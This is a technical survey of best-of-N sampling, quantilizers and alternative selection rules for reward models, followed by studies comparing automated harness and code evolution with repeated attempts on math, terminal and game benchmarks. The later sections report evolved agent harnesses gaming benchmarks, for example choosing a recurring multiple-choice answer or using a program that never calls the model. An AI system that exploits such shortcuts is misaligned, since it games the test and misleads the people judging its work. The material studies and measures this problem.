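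Here p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other response, so even perfect use of the data can't beat choosing the best of those 2pM. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more KL divergence doesn't raise the limit. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows with log N, so the useful N should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of data.

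The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so the experiments matter more than the proof. Aouad and colleagues repeated the Gao setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score each time. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M 99.0%, and M itself 57%. The first two are too close to distinguish for that proxy, but √(log M) fit the larger ones better. In either case, each further improvement takes several times as much preference data.

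### Quantilizers select less aggressively

Another way to limit the damage from a wrong score is to avoid always taking the highest-scoring sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, for what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. For a language model, it would be the reference model's responses to a prompt.

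A quantilizer samples only from the top fraction q of responses, so each of those becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and all others become impossible. The expected harm from anything the score ignores is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. This factor is 10 for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% and 100 for one that uses the top 1%. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy for a given limit on this factor. Rewind-and-repeat is a quantilizer if exactly the top fraction q of responses pass its threshold.

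Best-of-N gives a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's, because it makes no response more than N times as likely. But its guarantee is weaker at the same win rate. The average rank is 1 − q/2 for a quantilizer and N/(N+1) for best-of-N, and the two are equal when q = 2/(N+1).

| N | Largest increase in harm, best-of-N | Quantilizer with the same win rate | Largest increase in harm, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
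| 4 | 4 times | Top 40% | 2.5 times |
| 16 | 16 times | Top 11.8% | 8.5 times |
| 64 | 64 times | Top 3.1% | 32.5 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | Top 0.2% | 500.5 times |

The quantilizer's limit approaches half that of best-of-N as N grows, because best-of-N favors the highest ranks most, while a quantilizer treats all responses in its top fraction alike. In the example with a flawed top 1%, the quantilizer that matches best-of-64 would be right 73% of the time instead of 61%. It would also be slightly farther from the reference model, at 3.5 nats instead of 3.2. The guarantees for both methods weaken as selection gets stronger.

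The protection also depends on the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human demonstrations. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model is a less convincing base, since it may often make mistakes that the reward model overlooks. If 5% of its responses are confidently wrong and the reward model scores them highly, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% could return one of them half the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, adds that choosing the fraction q is itself risky. Lowering q seems to improve results but raises the risk of a failure, which may come suddenly.

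Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee much faster. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and the same arithmetic applies to a best-of-N agent. If the agent chooses among 16 complete rollouts, no rollout becomes more than 16 times as likely. If it instead chooses the best of 16 actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become up to 16^10 (about a trillion) times as likely, so the bound offers practically no protection.

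## Is there a better way to choose among the same samples?

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring sample, but other rules can choose from the same scored batch. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal and propose a replacement called InferenceTimePessimism. Sriraman and Block, in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, prove that best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The two results are compatible because the papers define success differently.

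### A limit that applies to every selection rule

Huang and colleagues compare the selected response with one from a better comparison policy and ask how much true reward the selection rule loses on average. They measure the reward model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on the reference model's responses. How hard the comparison policy is to match depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = the average, over the comparison policy's responses, of (its probability for the response) / (the reference model's probability)

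Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the comparison policy returns only those correct answers, in the same proportions. Each correct answer becomes 20 times as likely, so C = 20. (This is a different quantity from coverage, the share of tasks solved within k attempts.)

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule there are cases in which the loss is at least

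¼ √(C · ε²)

With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.11. More samples don't help, because it comes from the reward model. The model's squared error is averaged over all responses, but the errors may be concentrated in a few. If they all fall on the 5% of responses that the comparison policy returns, the typical error there is √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, and the scores are little help in picking out the good responses among them.

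### Where best-of-N falls short

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-N is at most

C/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term is the risk that no sample is good enough, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the damage from overrated responses. Best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, so the errors that matter may be concentrated in 1/N of the responses, where their typical size is √N · ε.

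The two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the loss is then about (C · ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case best-of-N can't improve on this dependence on ε. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the limit for an ideal rule would shrink by the same factor, but the loss of best-of-N would shrink only by a factor of a hundred.

Best-of-N does much better if the comparison policy raises no response's probability by much more than C. In the example with correct answers, every ratio is 20, and a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. Best-of-N does worse when the comparison policy raises the probability of a few rare responses by far more than C. If rewards are normally distributed and the ideal RLHF policy raises the average by one standard deviation, C is e, or about 2.7, but the probability ratio grows without bound as the reward increases.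 A small N then misses the rare responses, and a large N makes scoring errors more likely to affect the choice.

### How InferenceTimePessimism works

InferenceTimePessimism uses a second parameter, β, to control how strongly it selects, so N only determines how much it samples. The steps are:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the batch equals 1.
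3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), so that responses below the cutoff get zero.
4. Go through a second batch, accept each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If the rule accepts nothing, the theoretical version returns one more ordinary sample. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues fell back on best-of-N instead. They also reused the first batch for step 4.

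In the pen example, the scores were 0.4, 2.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The table gives each sample's share of the total weight.

| β | Cutoff λ | Sample 1 (24 dollars) | Sample 2 (8 dollars) | Sample 3 (6 dollars) | Sample 4 (24 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

A small β gives best-of-4, and a larger one spreads the choice over more samples. No response becomes more than roughly R/β times as likely, where R is the range of possible scores. Drawing more samples makes the cutoff more accurate without making the selection more aggressive, so the guarantee holds for any fixed β, however large N is.

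The weights come from maximizing the average score minus β times a chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the rule's own output. Reward errors can do damage of up to about √(C · ε²), so penalizing C limits the damage. A KL penalty doesn't always give the same guarantee, and applying it by accepting and rejecting samples can take far more samples. At R/β = 10, the chi-squared version needs on the order of 10 samples, while the KL version can need 22,000.

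When β is near ε/√C, InferenceTimePessimism is within a constant factor of the best any rule can do. Developers usually don't know ε or C, so they have to tune β on data.

### The experiment on grade-school math

Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses to each GSM8K problem from several small language models, then simulated both methods on random subsets. With OASST, the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of its answers kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and then leveled off.

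The next table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single sample, with 8,192 samples for both methods.

| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +12.1% | +12.0% |
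| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same sampling budget, but they used the best β for their own method and kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N, which is far too many samples for a weak reward model. Best-of-N still did clearly better on Mistral-7B with ArmoRM. On one problem that they examined closely, ArmoRM scored a correct answer higher than any wrong answer. A large N is safe in such a case, and a cautious rule loses accuracy without any benefit.

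Huang and colleagues describe best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism as "similar" when N is properly tuned. Sriraman and Block go further, claiming that in the same experiments tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. On either reading, InferenceTimePessimism's gain comes from avoiding a badly chosen N. The theory also predicts a near tie on these tasks, because answers are either right or wrong. A 128-question trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to separate the methods.

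### Why best-of-N is optimal for win rate

Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against a single sample from the reference model. They define the reward model's pairwise error, e, as how often it ranks two of the reference model's responses differently from the true reward. A pair counts as half an error if only one of the two rewards gives a tie. Doubling all the scores changes neither e nor the response that best-of-N picks.

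They also replace the coverage coefficient with an excess, E(M). It is the sum, over all responses, of any probability the comparison policy assigns beyond M times the reference model's. In the example with 5% correct answers, E(10) is 50% and E(20) is zero.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy's by at most

N · e + E(N)

The first term comes from the factor-N bound. If no response becomes more than N times as likely, misordered comparisons become at most N times as common. The second term is the loss from drawing too few samples.

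For any selection rule, Sriraman and Block construct a case in which the loss is at least about the smallest value of M · e + E(M) over all M. Best-of-N reaches that value, up to a logarithm, when the developer sets N close to the M that minimizes it. They also show that matching a policy that makes some responses M times as likely can take about M samples even with a perfect scorer, so no rule could use far fewer samples.

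### Which assumption reverses the verdict

The two papers use different measures of the reward model's error and of success. The decisive difference is that one measures success by average true reward and the other by win rate.

Suppose the best 1% of responses have a true reward of 1, the next 9% have 0.2, and the rest have 0. A rule that always returns a response from the second group loses 80% of the possible reward, but its win rate is still 94.5%, compared with 99.5% for a rule that always returns one from the best group. Sriraman and Block explain that earlier lower bounds rely on cases like this, in which rare responses affect the average reward a lot but the win rate very little.

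| Reward model's error | Measure of success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average true reward | Best-of-N can be suboptimal; InferenceTimePessimism is optimal |
| Pairwise error | Win rate | Well-tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithm |
| Pairwise error | Average true reward | No rule has a guarantee if rewards are unbounded |

The last row shows that changing only the error measure would not be enough to fix best-of-N. A reward model can rank nearly all pairs correctly even when its scores give no information about how much better one response is than another.

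For tasks with right and wrong answers, the two measures of success are equivalent, because the win rate is ½ + (a − b)/2, where a is the probability that the method is right and b is the probability that the reference model is right. Both papers conclude that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal for these tasks. Their conclusions differ only for graded quality, as in essays or proofs with partial credit, where the right measure depends on whether the size of a reward difference matters.

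### When the order is right but the scale is wrong

InferenceTimePessimism uses the size of the scores, so it can choose poorly even when the reward model ranks the responses almost perfectly. Sriraman and Block prove that its loss in win rate can be any number of times larger than that of a rank-based rule, even with the best β. The next table illustrates their construction with invented numbers.

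| Kind of response | Share of samples | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. All its errors involve the flawed responses, but it also scores the good responses only slightly above the ordinary ones. A policy that always returned a good response would win 95.0% of comparisons.

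| Selection rule, with its best setting | Chance of a flawed response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | 9.2% | 86.3% |
| Best-of-38 | 3.7% | 90.6% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1.0% | 94.1% |

InferenceTimePessimism gives a flawed response ten times the weight of a good one because the flawed response's score is ten times as high. A larger β would reduce that ratio but would also give weight to ordinary responses. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues still holds, but it is uninformative here because the reward model's squared error is so large.

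### Choosing at random from the top

The last rule in the table is Sriraman and Block's proposed variant, which draws N samples, ranks them by score and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. This is a quantilizer that uses the top fraction 1/M. They add a proof that it is optimal for win rate when M is well chosen, and calculate how closely a finite batch approximates the exact top fraction.

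With M = 16, no response becomes more than 16 times as likely, the same limit as for best-of-16. The variant can use extra samples without raising that limit.

| Samples drawn | Rule | Win rate by the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Return the best (best-of-16) | 94.1% |
| 64 | Random choice from the top 4 | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | Random choice from the top 63 | 96.8% |

The ceiling is 96.9%, so most of the improvement comes from the first 64 samples. Sixty-four samples take four times as much compute as 16, and a user who accepts a higher limit could get 98.5% from best-of-64 instead. The variant suits someone who distrusts the reward model's highest scores but has compute to spare.

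M still needs tuning, as N does for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever users don't need a guarantee that extra samples are harmless. Their paper is theoretical, so its support for the variant comes from proofs.

The guarantees are also weaker when the opponent isn't the reference model. Benchmarks often measure win rate against a strong outside model such as GPT-4. The error term is then multiplied by the highest ratio, across all responses, of the opponent's probability of giving that response to the reference model's. This ratio can be enormous when answers are long and the two models write in different styles.

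### Softer selection and Markov chains

Soft Best-of-n, from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), draws n samples and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). The temperature λ applies to this selection, not to token sampling. In the pen example, the correct sample has a 55% chance of being chosen at λ = 1 and a 92% chance at λ = 0.25. The method approaches best-of-n as λ approaches zero, and a uniformly random choice as λ grows.

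As n grows with λ fixed, the output approaches the ideal RLHF policy, with λ as the strength of its KL penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ))

With 16 samples and λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.09 nats, so the approximation is good. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 344 nats, and reducing it to 0.1 nats would take about 55,000 samples. The method can therefore imitate gentle RLHF with few samples, but not aggressive RLHF.

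The evidence that Soft Best-of-n improves on best-of-n is an example with three possible outputs. Best-of-n earned visibly less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence until n reached about 50, whereas Soft Best-of-n stayed close to the ideal throughout. There is less room for improvement on long answers with normally distributed rewards, where best-of-n already gets at least 91% of the largest possible gain in average score. Both methods draw and score n samples, so they use the same amount of compute. The comparison varies n, which is fairer to best-of-n than fixing n at one large value. But it measures the score itself, so it doesn't test whether softer selection protects against a faulty reward model.

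QAlign, which Faria and Smith proposed in 2025, aims at the same ideal policy but uses a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response is a modified version of the one before. At each step it cuts the current response at a random point, lets the reference model write a new ending and scores the result. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((new score − old score)/β) × old length / new length)

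With β = 1 and equal lengths, the chain always accepts a move from a score of 1.5 to 2.1, and it accepts the reverse move with a 55% chance. Sometimes accepting lower-scoring responses stops the chain from climbing toward the highest score. In the long run, it visits each response as often as the ideal policy would produce it, so running it longer doesn't make the selection more aggressive.

Comparing QAlign with best-of-N at equal compute takes some care. A random cut replaces about half a response on average, so 16 steps generate roughly as many tokens as eight full responses but require 16 scorings. The steps must also run one after another, while best-of-N can draw its samples in parallel. If the user takes a majority vote over the chain's answers, the baseline should include a vote over independent samples. Otherwise, the benefit of voting would look like a benefit of the chain.

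### Penalties for unusual answers

Other methods still pick the highest-scoring sample but change the score. Jinnai and colleagues add a minimum Bayes risk term, which is the candidate's average similarity to all the samples in the batch. An answer unlike the others then needs a higher reward to win. In the pen example, suppose similarity is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise. The 24-dollar answers then average 0.5 and the others 0.25. The method returns the correct answer, 8 dollars, until the weight on similarity exceeds 6.8, after which it returns the most common answer, 24 dollars, which is wrong.

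The weight moves the method between best-of-N and a kind of majority vote. The method should help most when the reward model overrates strange responses, and least when the model's mistakes are common. It would not have corrected the case where the scorer overrated the 6-dollar answer, because that answer is no more unusual than the right one. It uses the same samples as best-of-N, and the only extra computation is measuring similarities, 120 pairs for 16 samples. Sriraman and Block group the method with other practical remedies that have no theoretical guarantee substantially better than best-of-N's.

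The caution method, which Yu, Wu and Block published in April 2026, trains a second model on typical responses and uses that model's prediction error as a sign of how unfamiliar a new response is. It then subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. The name contrasts with "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where agents get a bonus for situations they predict badly.

The apparent advantage of such a method depends on the baseline. Suppose the accuracy of best-of-N peaks at 80% and falls to 70% at N = 512. A method that scores 80% with 512 samples then beats best-of-512 by 10 points but only equals tuned best-of-N, which uses fewer samples. Only accuracy above 80% would show that the method selects better. The penalty also needs training data and a weight of its own, and it can cause a correct answer to be rejected because it is unusual.

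### Choosing N in practice

The theory gives the direction in which to adjust N, but not its value. If a reward model orders 25% of pairs wrongly, the guarantee from Sriraman and Block allows for an error of 4 × 25%, or the entire win rate, at N = 4. Real reward models usually do much better than this worst case because their mistakes aren't all concentrated among the highest scores. A developer therefore has to measure how quality changes with N.

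One large batch per prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts like those the system will receive.
2. Draw K responses to each, where K is the largest N under consideration, and score them.
3. Judge the true quality of the responses with an answer key, tests or people.
4. Calculate the expected quality of best-of-n for every n up to K.
5. Choose the smallest n whose result is close to the best, and check it on prompts not used so far.

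Step 4 needs no further sampling. If the K responses are in order from lowest to highest score, the one in position i is the best of a random group of n with probability

(number of ways to choose n − 1 from i − 1) / (number of ways to choose n from K)

In the pen example, K = 4 and only the top-scoring response is right, so the estimated accuracy is 25% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2 and 75% for n = 3. With 500 prompts and K = 256, the developer generates 128,000 responses once.

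The judgments are the expensive part when people have to make them. They can limit themselves to judging the winners at a few values of N, such as 4, 16 and 64, because the curve is usually flat near its peak. Small differences between neighboring values of N mean little anyway, since at 80% accuracy, 500 prompts give a standard error of 1.8 points.

The result is an average over prompts, so the best N for a particular prompt may be quite different. It also applies only to the models, sampling temperature and kinds of prompt tested. Replacing the reward model can change the best N a lot, so the developer should repeat the measurement afterward.

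Rival methods need labeled prompts to set β, M, λ or a penalty weight, so a fair comparison lets best-of-N use the same prompts to choose N, up to the same limit on samples. Without labels, none of these settings can be tuned, and a small N, such as 4 to 16, is a reasonable default.

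## Do automated methods for improving agents beat repeated attempts?

An agent's results depend on both the model and its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model). Developers have mostly improved harnesses by hand, reading failed attempts, working out the cause and changing a prompt or a tool. Newer systems have a model propose the changes instead. These systems can make hundreds of attempts while doing so, so the fair test is to compare them with the original agent given the same number of attempts.

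*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) found that simple strategies, such as trying again after a failed test, were about as accurate as much more elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The simple strategies also cost less.

### How harnesses and programs evolve

Harness evolution repeats a short loop:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with the current harness.
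2. A proposer, which may be the same model or a stronger one, reads the attempts and their results and edits the harness.
3. The agent attempts the tasks again with the new harness, and the system records the score.
4. After several rounds, the system keeps the harness with the highest score.

Code evolution applies a similar loop to a program that solves one problem. In circle packing, for example, the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A model writes a program that outputs the positions and radii, and a checker confirms that no circles overlap, then adds up the radii. The model then sees some of the earlier programs and writes new versions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's open-source ShinkaEvolve both work this way, with additional methods for choosing which programs to revise.

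Repeated sampling can enter these methods in three ways:

- The search attempts the same tasks in every round. If each round has a 30% chance of solving a task and the edits change nothing, five rounds still have an 83% chance of solving it at least once.
- The system keeps the highest-scoring of many harnesses or programs, which is best-of-N applied to designs. If the scores are noisy, the winner's score is probably too high.
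- The finished harness may make several attempts at each task, for example by asking the model five times and taking a majority vote.

A matched budget therefore has to give the original agent the same model, background information and access to test results, as well as the same number of model calls.

### Nine mathematics problems at 20 dollars each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematics problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, with a budget of 20 dollars per problem.

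Independent sampling generates each program separately and keeps the best one. Sequential conditioned sampling generates programs in batches of 20. For each batch after the first, the model is shown three programs from the previous batch that ran without errors, along with their scores. These are chosen at random, regardless of score. The process starts over after ten batches.

| Method | Better than ShinkaEvolve | Equal | Worse |
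|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or exceeded ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six, but these counts include ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 33% for independent sampling and 56% for sequential sampling. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402, but this win means little because AlphaEvolve had found 593.

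Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a few of these results could easily change if the runs were repeated. The experiment gives no sign that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery helps, since sequential sampling did about as well without it. The evidence for fully independent sampling is weaker. Both simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

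How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, which concerns a function and its Fourier transform, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to let programs adjust eight coefficients instead of four. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

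Hints in the prompt can also make one method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which suggests placing larger circles near the center, but in one of three runs with a prompt that left out such hints. The hints made both simple methods perform worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's typical mistakes.

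Independent sampling did poorly when programs needed debugging. In ten machine learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, it matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, only twice, while sequential sampling did so six times. New programs almost never ran the first time, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step to both simple methods where the model used error messages to fix its code. But on ten optimization problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve eight times.

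### Choosing a harness by a noisy score

Gideoni and colleagues also tested three ways of designing a harness for AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They used ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling of 50 designs. Each harness could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The search scored every harness on three passes through the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested the winner on the 2025 questions.

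All three winning evolved harnesses were less accurate on the 2025 questions than a majority vote over several answers. Their accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the two years, compared with about 5 points for majority voting. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the harnesses' accuracy fell so much more.

Noise in the scores can explain most of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a harness's score to half a point would take more than 60 passes through the 30 questions. With three passes, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good harnesses would then appear about 5 points better than it is by luck.

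Giving every harness a short test, then giving only the top 20% a longer one, reduces this problem. It also requires about half as much testing as giving every harness the longer test. With this change and a better statistical comparison, independent sampling found a harness about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which requires no search.

### Five attempts at terminal tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. Each method started with a minimal harness whose only tool was the command line, and had five attempts per task. The results are averages over two runs.

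Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts. Sequential refinement shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt before the next one. Harness evolution uses the Agentic Harness Engineering system to edit a single harness, shared by all the tasks, after each round. Harness scaling edits a separate harness for each task. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

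| Method | Without tests, one final answer | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | – | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model had to choose among its five parallel attempts itself, which still raised the average by about 4 points. Harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness. With GPT-5.4, it lowered the result from 75.3% to 69.7%, apparently because the model misjudged its own attempts and made harmful edits.

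In the setting with tests, Wang and colleagues report 82.0% as both the pass@1 and the pass@5 of parallel sampling. The benchmark's own tests select the correct attempt if there is one, so 82.0% is the share of tasks solved by at least one of five attempts. The comparable figure for harness evolution is its pass@5 of 79.0%, not its pass@1 of 69.7%. Parallel sampling therefore leads by 3 points, or fewer than three tasks, rather than by 12 points.

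A gap of 3 points may well be noise. The initial harness with GPT-5.4 mini solved 59.4% of tasks in the first experiment and 56.9% in the second, although nothing about the single attempt had changed. So the results with tests don't show that parallel sampling beats harness evolution, but they also give no evidence that the edits add anything beyond what five ordinary attempts achieve.

Test results were more useful as feedback on the task at hand. Sequential refinement solved 5 percentage points more tasks than parallel sampling with the same number of attempts. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, parallel sampling covered 88.7% of tasks, sequential refinement 93.1%, harness scaling 94.4% and harness evolution 86.5%. An agent that can run the tests does better when it reads the results before trying again, whether it then revises its solution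 or the harness for that task.

### Does an evolved harness work on new tasks?

The main argument for evolving a harness is that developers can reuse it, and counting attempts on the same tasks leaves this out. Parallel sampling takes five attempts on every future task, but a better harness would keep helping without extra attempts.

Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on ten others and testing it on the remaining 34. The chosen version solved 63.2% of the test tasks on average, the same as the initial harness. The score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and fell by 1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini, each a difference of about one attempt out of 68. There is no evidence of a gain here, though the test is too small to rule out one of a few points.

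Many of the examined edits recorded facts about particular tasks. In harness scaling, for example, one task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset. After a failure, the proposer added the dataset's structure and the right tokenizer setting to the prompt, and the agent then succeeded. Another edit specified which version of a program to install. Such notes help with the same task but are useless for most others.

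### Separating overfitting from extra attempts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to divide the gain from an evolved harness into three parts. It needs four scores on the tasks used in the search:

- A, the score of the original harness
- B, the score of the original harness with as much inference compute as the evolved one uses
- C, the score of the evolved harness after removing any shortcuts specific to the benchmark
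- D, the score of the evolved harness

An evolved harness's gain can be split into the gain from extra compute, the gain from overfitting, and a remainder. Suppose the original harness scores 40% with one attempt per task and 50% with several, while the evolved harness scores 80%, or 55% without its shortcuts. Of the 40-point gain, 10 points come from extra compute (50 − 40) and 25 from overfitting (80 − 55), so at most 5 points (55 − 50) reflect a better design.

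An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes how to match the compute, and a person reviews both steps. The gain from any shortcut they miss stays in the remainder, so Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit on real improvement.

Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%, so better design accounted for at most 32%.

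| Benchmark | Main source of the gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LiveMath, multiple-choice mathematics | Overfitting | Choosing a recurring answer without solving the problem |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | Overfitting | A 503-line program that never calls the model |
| CREATE, creative associations | Extra compute | More model calls to produce more answers |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | Remainder | A warning when an action has no effect |

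The LiveMath shortcut is to choose the option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 questions used for the search and was right all 21 times, so an agent could score 60% by choosing it whenever it appeared. All three evolution systems found this shortcut.

Testing on new questions from the same benchmark doesn't reveal such a shortcut if those questions share the pattern. With one evolved harness, a tiny Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. When Ding and colleagues chose the harness using separate validation questions, results improved in 10 of 16 cases and worsened in the other 6.

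The 14% for extra compute counts only the extra model calls that the finished harness makes. It excludes the repeated attempts during the search, which explain much of harness evolution's pass@5 on Terminal-Bench, so it doesn't show that repeated attempts matter little to harness evolution in general. The 14% also depends on how the extra attempts with the original harness are combined. If an oracle picks the best of ten, the gain from extra compute will look larger than what a user could get.

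A large remainder can also disappear on new tasks. In two of the SWE-bench cases, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra compute, so they attributed the whole gain to the remainder. But both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on tasks that weren't used in the search.

### Editing the best program so far

The results so far suggest that elaborate search adds little, but feedback from earlier attempts can help a lot. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method that adds this feedback to repeated sampling and almost nothing else. It has the model write 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, runs them all, and replaces that program if the best edit scores at least as high. In the paper's comparison, repeated sampling always edits the original program.

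Both methods receive the same number of scores, but Hill Sampling also uses them during the search, which helps when a solution builds up in steps. Suppose a program needs three successive improvements, and each edit has a 1% chance of making the next one. A single edit has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so 1,000 independent edits will succeed about 0.1% of the time. If the method keeps each improvement before looking for the next, 1,000 edits will succeed more than 99% of the time. This assumes the score rises after every improvement. If it rises only at the end, the method can't use it to choose which edits to keep.

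Beck and colleagues compared the methods on three of the nine mathematics problems above, with the same number of model outputs for each method and three runs per problem. Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing. On a problem about the overlap between two functions, Hill Sampling had the best results, although repeated sampling also had a high average. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the methods didn't differ significantly. Each problem used a different open-weight model, so either the problem or the model could have caused this variation.

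The same paper claims a record for circle packing, but this is weaker evidence than the matched comparison. The new sum of radii is larger than the best previously published sum by only about three parts in a billion, and the record run gave each program more time than the main comparison did.

On the overlap problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding to Hill Sampling by keeping several good programs, favoring variety, and showing the model the output of its code. None of these additions gave a significant improvement. Training the model during the search often raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score, which is the only one that matters in a search for a single record.

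### Games whose rules the agent must discover

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains when they moved from terminal tasks to games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agent had 2,000 actions per game. The harness was fixed in one condition, while in the other the agent could write its own notes, instructions and tools as it played.

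| Model | Score, fixed harness | Score, changing harness | Levels solved, fixed harness | Levels solved, changing harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 4.5 of 7.3 | 6.2 of 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 | 3.5 of 7.3 | 4.8 of 7.3 |

The score rose by about 80% with both models, but the number of levels solved rose by less than 40%. The score rose more because it also rewards efficiency. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets only a quarter of the credit for a level. The changing harness therefore helped the agent solve more levels and solve them in fewer actions.

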